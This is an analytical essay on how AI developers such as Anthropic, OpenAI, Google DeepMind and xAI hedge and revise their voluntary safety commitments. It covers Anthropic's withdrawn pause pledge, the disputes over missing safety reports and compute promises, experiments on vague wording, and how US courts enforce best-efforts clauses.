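Other wording is the same or softer. Google DeepMind dropped "if deemed necessary" from the statement that safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", but "may" still leaves the choice to the company. The framework has a new section on governance but still doesn't name the appropriate governance function, and it keeps the competitor clauses. Google DeepMind had promised to update the framework and now promises to review it every year. This is a weaker promise, though a reasonable one if a review finds nothing to change. The document's new list of changes includes the new thresholds and security level, but not the change from updating to reviewing.

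On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second safety framework to explain how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The first version of the Preparedness Framework included a commitment to a dedicated workstream for identifying new kinds of risk, but SaferAI had already found that commitment missing from the later version it scored.

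OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk sufficiently. However, it doesn't specify what probability of harm is acceptable. One threshold for biological and chemical threats compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021. Competitors' releases don't change this baseline, which shows that a fixed one is possible. OpenAI also promises to publish material changes to the framework, with justifications, within 30 days, which would have answered SaferAI's complaint about unexplained revisions.

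The new framework gives OpenAI more discretion in the areas where SaferAI had already found some. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, and it uses its risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Risk assessment "may take place" during development, so OpenAI could wait until just before release and still comply with the wording.

xAI has revised its framework at least twice since August 2025. In December, xAI (2025) listed the Frontier Model Forum's best practices, such as red-teaming protocols, among the standards it would evaluate each year and integrate into its benchmarks and safeguards. The corresponding passage in the version of June 30, 2026 from xAI (2026) keeps the other two standards on the list and omits the Forum. The June version also includes the sentence "We may change our approach over time", in a passage that matches one of Google DeepMind's almost word for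 word. Companies can evidently adopt each other's hedges as easily as the stronger practices that SaferAI hoped they would copy.

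## Is an open hedge better than a firm promise that may not be kept?

Anthropic has tried both a firm promise and an open hedge. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it withdrew that commitment and published its reasons.

### A firm promise with a growing exception, 2023–2025

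The first version of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, for example, was a stricter set for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. But the policy left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, so Anthropic had made a firm promise to stop without clearly specifying what would let it start again.

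At first, according to Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

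Suppose a well-meaning competitor released a model above the threshold with slightly weaker filters. In 2023 Anthropic would still have had to keep its own safeguards in place, because the competitor was neither a bad actor nor about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could have relaxed those safeguards.

Anthropic put the wider exception in a footnote, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anyone who read only the summary would have seen an unconditional promise.

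In March 2025, shortly before ASL-3 came into use, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. When Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, which concerned ASL-4. The outlet later clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, did discuss the change. Anthropic had therefore disclosed it, but only to people who read that copy.

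The other change, on May 14, 2025, was to a footnote on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The earlier text exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote exempted all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the company no longer had to be secure against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than through theft. That may well be right, but Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month, so it eased the standard just before it had to meet it.

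### The evaluations that finished three days late

The three-day delay that Anthropic reported in its 2024 review of its own compliance was plainly a breach, because the policy set an exact three-month interval. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed other shortfalls that were harder to classify.

The policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that tests should give warning well before a model reached a dangerous capability. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish that buffer, and it relied on rough predictions because its methods couldn't support confident ones. It had also replaced some of the test tasks the policy specified with ones it considered better, which on one reading required amending the policy.

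Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of compliance. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. It kept a rule that a large increase in effective computing power would trigger tests sooner. This reasoning is plausible, but the company could also have kept the three-month rule and published an explanation whenever it was late. Under the new interval, finishing tests three days after the three-month mark is no longer a breach, and outsiders don't hear about it.

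### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the pause commitment and divided the rest of the policy into three parts, according to how firmly the company commits to each. All three parts address protecting model weights from theft.

| Part | What Anthropic promises | Example: theft of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral commitments | To do this whatever competitors do. | Keep the ASL-3 protections, or stronger ones. |
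| Industry-wide recommendations | To promote these, but not to follow them alone. | Security good enough to resist thieves backed by a state. |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | To publish goals and grade its own progress. | Launch research projects on unconventional forms of security. |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic changed the starting point for its future safeguards. It did not lower any it already had. Under the old policy, the company started from a high standard and could lower it if competitors didn't match it. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional, but when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is most of the time, the old one left Anthropic at the stricter standard and the new one leaves it at the looser one.

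The rewrite also removed a threshold that the company's models were approaching. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, based on the pace of AI progress. Critics can reasonably object to the timing, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the old threshold had not required.

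### Later versions and the hedges that remain

The four updates since then have tightened the policy in some ways and loosened it in others. Version 3.1 (April 2) clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which adds no duty. Version 3.2 (April 29) tightened the policy by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 (May 26) rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

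Version 3.4 (July 8) requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions in a public risk report. But it also cut the guaranteed readership of the unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, and narrowed the AI research threshold, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the old rate, AI would be doubling the pace of research, but the threshold would not be met because overall progress had not sped up. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the policy's recent changes, so readers no longer have to find them in a marked-up copy.

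Several of the remaining hedges depend on competitors. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard only if it could do so at comparable or lower cost. If a filter cost a competitor $5 million but would cost Anthropic $20 million because its systems work differently, the promise wouldn't apply. Anthropic compares the costs itself, probably without seeing the competitor's accounts.

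A stronger promise covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research. For these, Anthropic will match its competitors' overall level of safety and delay its own work until it does. The promise applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If even one of them can't, Anthropic is no longer bound.

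The hedge on outside review is easier to miss. A summary table near the front of Anthropic's current policy lists the company's plans for the AI research threshold, including risk reports subject to review by at least one disinterested outside expert. According to a footnote, the table is only an overview and adds no separate plans. Under the operative section, several pages later, review is automatic only if the report is also "significantly redacted". Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, and that review may be private. The redaction condition has the benefit of giving Anthropic a reason to publish nearly everything.

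### The case for hedging

A promise to pause when a model crosses a threshold is little help if nobody can tell whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic found its old promise hard to apply for this reason, as its experience with biological risk shows. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial. Its results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models exist.

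At ASL-3, Anthropic dealt with the uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards anyway, at reasonable cost. It doubts that it could do the same at higher levels. The research organisation RAND has described a security standard meant to withstand the most capable state attackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to achieve. A company that promises to meet such a standard without knowing how has in effect promised to stop.

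The prospect of having to stop also affects how a company interprets its own tests. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold could halt the business, the people making that judgement have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. When the evidence supports either answer, they can choose the convenient one without lying. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thought the old policy was harming the company's risk assessments in this way. Honest reporting should be easier when the findings don't automatically trigger a penalty.

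Anthropic's public explanation relied most on a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. The strength of this argument depends on how a pause would affect others. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible signal of danger that pushed others to act. Karnofsky expected it to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. Nobody has tested either prediction, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

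Another argument is about honesty. Williams and Freund set out three options for a company that can't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. The second option would tempt the company to understate the risk it was adding, and they prefer the third. Karnofsky leaned against a fourth option, keeping the promise until the company needed the escape clause, but conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong.

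Legal theory provides some of this support. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the choice depends largely on how often a law will apply. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle the right answer in advance, but a standard takes more work to apply, because someone has to settle the answer each time. With invented numbers, suppose a rule takes 100 hours to write and 1 hour per use, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 10 hours per use. Both have taken 110 hours after ten uses, and only after that does the rule take less time overall. If every case is different, the rule's advantage shrinks further, since a rule written for one case may not fit the next.

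On this reasoning, Anthropic should have rules for routine work, such as how often it tests its models, and a standard for the rare decision to halt development. But Anthropic has also loosened its routine rules on testing. Kaplow was writing about law, where a court or regulator eventually decides what a standard requires. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually decide. Kaplow's argument for deciding later therefore doesn't support letting the company make the decision.

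### Objections and replies

Many people lost trust in Anthropic over the change because they had understood the pause commitment as binding. It had always been conditional, but that is a weak defence because Anthropic put the promise in its opening lines and the condition in a footnote. As Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic also failed to correct the impression. The episode is a better argument for putting hedges where people will read them than for having made the promise.

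Some people say they relied on the firm version, including when they chose where to work. One critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made important decisions because of it. He also wished the original policy had seemed less like a unilateral commitment. The lack of specifics matters more for judging how much harm the change did than for judging whether people were entitled to rely on the promise, because the policy's own text was specific enough.

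A more practical worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a dangerous model. Williams and Freund accept this, since breaking a promise to pause would have attracted far more scrutiny than publishing a risk report in which the company admits the danger and justifies going ahead. They are less concerned than others because they already thought a pause unlikely. But even a one-in-ten chance that the promise would stop a catastrophic release has some value. Dropping the promise is justified only if more candid risk assessments bring a larger benefit, and so far nobody has measured either.

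Competitors might also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. There is limited evidence of this so far. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, in ways SaferAI criticised, but that was months before version 3.0, so they can't have been copying it. Google DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, tightened its thresholds but kept much of its discretion. Competitors could still follow Anthropic, because none has yet had to choose between a pause and an embarrassing amendment.

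If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pressing hard for regulation, and in early 2026 Williams and Freund thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. It has since done more. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for a law that would include speed limits on AI systems improving AI, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). He also wanted states to be free to go further in most areas, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported.

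It is harder to explain why Anthropic kept so few unilateral commitments. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or a board vote before any model above a certain capability is deployed. A company doesn't need to understand future models to promise a board vote, and it could keep that promise without falling behind its competitors. Uncertainty and competition therefore justify hedging the promise to pause, but not leaving out procedural promises like these.

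The non-binding goals have done better than sceptics might have expected. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined by January 1, 2027, with only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic graded its own result and had chosen goals it thought achievable. Still, the goal had a deadline and a standard for comparison, so the company could have visibly failed.

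### The pause of November 2026

Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met, and then slowed down. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the declaration, which Anthropic made in an amendment to its share prospectus on November 10, 2026. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain.

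As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, but the difference between them matters for the hedge on outside review. Unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review, one is compulsory only if a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold. Read literally, the policy lets Anthropic announce that it has met the threshold while having no model that triggers an automatic review.

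The declaration is some evidence for the argument about incentives, because Anthropic admitted to crossing an important line once the admission no longer threatened to stop its work. But companies also have legal reasons to be candid in a prospectus, so that change may not fully explain the admission.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to secure the models' weights and improve their alignment. Lotz reported that the delay was proactive and that no security incident had caused it. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

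The policy probably didn't require any of this. Its clause on delaying when Anthropic is ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and Amodei wrote that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". So a company can slow down without having promised to, which weakens the prediction that Anthropic would not slow down once the commitment was gone.

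However, a voluntary pause ends when the company chooses. Anthropic has not said how much its classifiers must improve, and it will extend the delay to pretraining only if it isn't satisfied with its own progress. The easiest of its new measures to check is a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on improving future models. Anthropic could check its own records to see whether it had used the model too early.

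## Do hedges weaken accountability in practice?

A hedge could weaken accountability in three ways. A company might do less of what it promised because the wording allows it to. It might behave exactly as before, while outsiders lose the ability to prove that it fell short. Or it might promise less, if it can get as much praise for a vague pledge as for a demanding one. The evidence is strongest that hedges make it harder to prove a company fell short. Evidence that vagueness reduces compliance comes mainly from laboratory games, and there is very little evidence on whether it makes promises less ambitious.

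### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive study of the 2023 White House commitments. It scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and a sixteenth, Apple, which signed in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

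The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One of the study's tables implies 23%, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.)

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, which does not prove that the company broke its commitment. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof of what they did, and a company with excellent security has some reason not to describe it. The 17% is therefore a better measure of disclosure than of how well companies guard their weights.

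The bug bounty results are more revealing, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so a company that mentions none probably has none. The promise was also among the firmest and easiest to check in the document, yet eight companies scored zero and the average score was 34%. Seven of those eight signed in September 2023, and their version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than the company's own best, so some could argue that none of their models were covered. Even so, firm wording didn't guarantee action.

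By contrast, fifteen of the sixteen companies passed an indicator that includes the phrase "as appropriate", on working with others towards ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. Some passed only because they made no audio or image models. A promise with few conditions is also easier to meet, so the high pass rate does not show that hedged promises produce better conduct.

The study's best evidence about hedges is how often its scorers disagreed. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363 (75.6%). They would have agreed about half the time by chance, since roughly half of the final scores were ones. The researchers named ambiguous wording as a core source of their disagreements, along with differences in how much detail companies published.

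Wang and colleagues had particular trouble scoring the sentence in which the companies "commit generally" to several aims, including empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children. They had to invent a test for each aim. For trust and safety teams, they required evidence that the company had such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. For protecting children, they gave Meta the point because it worked with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have refused Meta the point, and nothing in the commitment's wording would show which score was right.

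Companies also interpreted their commitments generously, so accounts of compliance could conflict without anyone lying. Salesforce counted a bug bounty programme as compliance without specifying that it covered AI systems. Meta counted publicly released material as sharing information with companies and governments, whereas Wang and colleagues required something beyond public disclosure.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before the companies signed or for similar companies that never signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better.

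### When did Google release Gemini 2.5 Pro?

On March 25, 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public without a safety report. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul, and a G7 code of conduct. The dispute lasted until at least August. The dates below come mainly from TIME and from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

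| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report. |
| April 3 | Explained that it had published no report because the release was experimental. |
| April 16 | Published a short model card and relabelled the model a "preview". |
| April 28 | Expanded the card to 17 pages and mentioned external testers without naming them. |
| Late June | Published a longer report. |
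| August | Named several of the external testers to TIME. |

On August 29, in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

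Google's explanation for the missing report depended on what counts as a release. Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, had said in April that an experimental release let the company gather feedback before a production launch, when it would publish a model card. On that view, the report wasn't due yet. But days earlier, as TIME noted, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The parliamentarians argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

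Google's critics have the stronger argument. Google's definition would let a company release a product and delay its report for as long as it called the product experimental. In a footnote to *Model cards*, Google DeepMind describes the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro as released "as an experimental model only". If a report is due only at a production launch, a model like that never needs one. Google's position was at least consistent with its safety framework at the time, which required an approved safety case only before general availability.

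Even under the parliamentarians' definition, most of the alleged breaches are hard to prove. The Seoul signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had done so. The signatories also promised public reporting but set no deadline. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after release. That timing would have broken a firm promise of government testing before release, but the companies had promised only to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that earlier testing was appropriate and that Google had failed to consider it.

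PauseAI made a similar distinction, accusing Google of violating the "spirit" of the hedged promise on testing but of "explicitly" violating another promise, to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. The second charge is the strongest, because a company can't keep that promise by refusing to answer, and Google had not answered when reporters asked in April. In August it named the institute and three private testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google's remaining defence is that the promise had no deadline, but that is weak after five months.

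*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. In Google's case, journalists quickly noticed the missing report, so vague wording didn't prevent scrutiny. Parliamentarians then demanded a justification but had no power to insist on a full one, and nobody could rule on whether "experimental" was a good excuse. If the Seoul commitments had required a report on the first day that the public could use a model, Google could still have missed the deadline, but it couldn't plausibly have denied missing it.

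OpenAI used a similar defence that April. It said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, pointed out that OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published safety results. Google's defence depended on the meaning of "release" and OpenAI's on the meaning of "frontier". Neither company needed a hedge like "as appropriate", so a reader who checks a document only for hedges or weak verbs could miss the words that matter most.

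The parliamentarians asked for a definition of deployment, a timetable for reports and the names of testers for every model. Google stood by its testing and reporting, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. The next month, its new safety framework required an approved safety case before limited releases too, although the timing alone doesn't show that the letter influenced it.

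### OpenAI's promise of 20%

If vague wording makes breaches hard to prove, a number should make them easier to prove. In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly from specialised chips.

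OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. Managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The promise was less precise than it looked. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. To see how much this matters, suppose that the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

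| Reading of the promise | Units owed in the first year | Units owed over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year, making 20% in total | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year for three years, then 17% | 1 | 20 |

A team that received 1.5 units in the first year would be far behind on the first two readings and ahead of schedule on the last. The actual team received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation. On the last reading, most of the computing power isn't due until the year ending in July 2027, so nobody could yet prove a breach.

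OpenAI could also argue that other teams' work counts towards the 20%, because it promised the computing power to "solving the problem", not to the team, and expected many other teams to contribute. Neither argument is very convincing from a company that turned down the team's requests and then disbanded it within a year. But an outsider can't refute them without OpenAI's records, which the company hadn't promised to publish.

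The number still helped because Kahn's sources could compare it with what the team received. A promise of "substantial computing power" would have given them little basis for comparison. But the public learned of the shortfall only because insiders spoke anonymously, some of them afraid of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. By contrast, when Anthropic finished evaluations three days late, the company had both an exact interval and a published review of its own compliance.

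OpenAI has also kept a precise promise. In October 2025 it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that gave its nonprofit foundation a year to add a director who didn't also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The foundation announced one, Paul Christiano, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since only two of the foundation's eleven directors now sit on its board alone. That criticism has some merit, because a company can treat an exact target as the most it has to do. But the promise had a deadline, a public result and an official with reason to check it. It also demanded far less of OpenAI than a promise of a fifth of its computing power, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences mattered.

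### Experiments on vagueness

Researchers outside AI have tested the effects of vagueness more directly, because they can give some people a precise choice or message and others a vague one.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. One option gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, and the other gave them $5 each. Fourteen of 19 people (74%) chose the equal split.

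In another version, choosers still knew that the options would pay them $6 and $5, but not which was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 of 32 didn't. For 16 of the 32, the hidden payments were the same as in the first version. Only six of those 16, or 38%, chose $5 each. Many people who would apparently have been fair if they had known the facts took the extra dollar when they could avoid learning how it affected the stranger.

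A company that promises to test a model during training only "as appropriate" faces a similar temptation, because it can skip an inconvenient test. But the comparison is limited, because the players had made no promise, they were uncertain about facts rather than wording, and the groups were small. The experiment shows that people use an excuse for not knowing, but not that a committee of executives would use a hedge the same way when staff, journalists and regulators might later ask about it.

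Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) studied vague messages in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*. Two players decided whether to contribute to a shared project, and only the first, the leader, knew whether its value was low, intermediate or high. The follower saw what the leader did and could receive a message about the value. At the intermediate value, each player's own interest conflicted with the pair's. For example, if each dollar contributed returns 75 cents to each player, the contributor loses 25 cents but the pair gains 50. A leader who wants the follower to contribute therefore has a reason to hide the true value.

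When leaders had to send precise messages, they often lied by exaggerating an intermediate value. When they could be vague, they tended to do so for intermediate values but not for high ones. An attentive follower could have worked out what a vague message meant, but followers seemed not to notice and largely ignored the messages. The pairs cooperated about as well as before.

This result supports the idea that hedges hide things, but not the idea that they reduce cooperation. Vagueness let leaders conceal an awkward fact without lying, and readers didn't treat it as a warning. However, the leaders were describing a fact, not making a promise, and hiding the truth helped the pair in this game.

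Readers of privacy policies seem to be more suspicious of vague wording. In *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016) collected vague terms from 15 policies, including modal verbs such as "may" and conditions such as "as appropriate". They ranked the wordings by asking people to compare pairs of statements. They then described situations in which a website wanted personal information, and found that people were less willing to share it when the policy's wording was vaguer.

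The results may differ because the privacy researchers asked people to think about risk, while the followers in the game could watch what the leader did and needed the message less. The privacy study also measured what people said they would do, and people often accept policies they haven't read. Still, if customers distrust vague wording, companies have a commercial reason to avoid some hedges.

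In *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) used such rankings to score whole policies for vagueness. They compared privacy notices under different kinds of regulation and found that notices were less vague where the government prescribed their form. Companies can therefore write more clearly when someone requires it. The scores measured only wording, so they don't show whether the companies handled data any better.

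### Compliance and ambition

None of this shows that an AI company has behaved worse because of a hedge. Even a finding that companies break hedged promises more often would not show that, because companies tend to hedge the duties they expect to be costly or difficult. They might have neglected those duties just as much under firm wording.

A better test would compare how one company carried out the same duty before and after its wording changed. Google DeepMind provided an opportunity in September 2025, when it made it optional to update safety cases after release. A researcher could count the updates under each wording and compare them with the number of new models and reported problems. But the researcher would need access to the safety cases and their revision history. The lack of such records makes it hard to prove a breach or to study whether hedges cause breaches.

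The evidence on ambition is thinner and mixed. When xAI revised its draft framework in 2025, it softened its verbs and removed its capability thresholds, so its promise became both vaguer and less ambitious. But the Seoul signatories promised to stop developing a dangerous model altogether, and they might have refused if governments had set the thresholds. So a hedge can make a company willing to sign a more ambitious promise, at least on paper. Researchers would need the drafts that companies rejected to find out how often this happens, and companies rarely publish those.

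## How do courts enforce "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" in contracts?

Outsiders can rarely prove that an AI company broke a hedged promise, but US courts have long decided whether businesses kept similar promises to each other. Businesses use effort standards when they can't guarantee a result. For example, a company can't guarantee that a regulator will approve its drug, but it can promise to try to get approval, which is an obligation of conduct.

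A court deciding whether a company tried hard enough starts with what the company promised and whether the contract defines the required effort. It then looks at which steps the company could have taken, which ones it took, and what a comparable business would have done. The outcome can also depend on who has to prove each point.

Under US law, every contract includes a duty of good faith, but an effort clause can require more. Mondaq's *Best Efforts and Endeavours* quotes the treatise *Farnsworth on Contracts*, which associates good faith with honesty and fairness but describes best efforts as having "diligence as its essence". A company that sincerely wanted to succeed but did very little could therefore be in breach.

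### Bloor v. Falstaff: a promise to sell beer

The leading US case began in March 1972, when the brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine beer brands. Falstaff paid $4 million and agreed to a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel it sold over the next six years. It also promised to "use its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". A separate clause required Falstaff to pay $1.1 million for each remaining year if it substantially discontinued distribution of Ballantine beer.

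For three years Falstaff spent about $1 million a year advertising Ballantine, and claimed to have lost $22 million on the brands. In the spring of 1975, Paul Kalmanovitz took control of the company, which was struggling to meet its payroll. He cut costs sharply, and Ballantine's sales collapsed. James Bloor, the trustee for the bankrupt seller, sued.

Judge Brieant's trial opinion in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1978) compared what Falstaff had done with what it could have done instead.

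| What Falstaff did | What else it could have done |
|---|---|
| Closed a New Jersey depot that supplied small shops and bars, without studying the effect on sales. | Looked for alternatives before closing it. |
| Used a New York distributor that owned a competing beer and served at most 2,000 of the depot's 15,000 or more accounts. | Explored an offer from another distributor, which could reach about 13,000 retailers at no cost to Falstaff. |
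| Stopped setting goals for its salesmen. | Kept setting them, which would also have cost nothing. |
| Cut Ballantine's advertising to about $115,000 a year. | Promoted the beer more once its finances recovered. It earned $8.7 million in 1976. |

Falstaff argued that it had promised only "its" best efforts, so the court should judge it by its own strained finances. Bloor wanted it held to the standard of an "average, prudent, comparable" brewer. Brieant drew on both arguments in ruling that Falstaff didn't have to promote Ballantine as a giant like Anheuser-Busch could have, but that its capabilities included both its cash and the marketing expertise of a comparable brewer. By that standard, Falstaff had broken its promise.

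Falstaff appealed, but Judge Friendly's opinion in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979) upheld the result. It held that Falstaff didn't have to bankrupt itself, or even sell Ballantine at a substantial loss, but couldn't put profit above everything else without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales. Falstaff argued that it had cut back on its own beers in the same way. Friendly replied that Falstaff was free to sacrifice sales of its own brands, but had promised someone else to maintain Ballantine's.

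For anyone outside a company, the most useful part of the opinion is about who has to prove what. Bloor only had to show that Falstaff "simply didn't care" about Ballantine's sales volume, not exactly which steps would have worked. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant to promote the beer without financial disaster. This makes sense because Falstaff knew far more than Bloor about what it could have afforded.

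To calculate damages, Brieant compared Ballantine with Rheingold and Schaefer, two other cheap beers sold mainly in the Northeast. In 1976 their combined sales were 86.74% of their 1974 level. If Ballantine had declined at the same rate, it would have sold 1,220,431 barrels instead of 582,920. The difference was 637,511 barrels, or about $318,755 in royalties. Brieant made similar estimates for the rest of the period from September 1975 to March 1978. He then made small deductions, including one for sales that Falstaff had lost by ending illegal practices such as commercial bribery.

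The damages for breach of the best efforts clause came to $628,528.10, and unpaid royalties brought the total to about $1.3 million before interest. Friendly accepted that the damages might be too high, since Falstaff didn't necessarily have to do everything that Rheingold and Schaefer did. But when a breach has clearly caused a loss, uncertainty about the amount doesn't free the party that broke the contract from liability.

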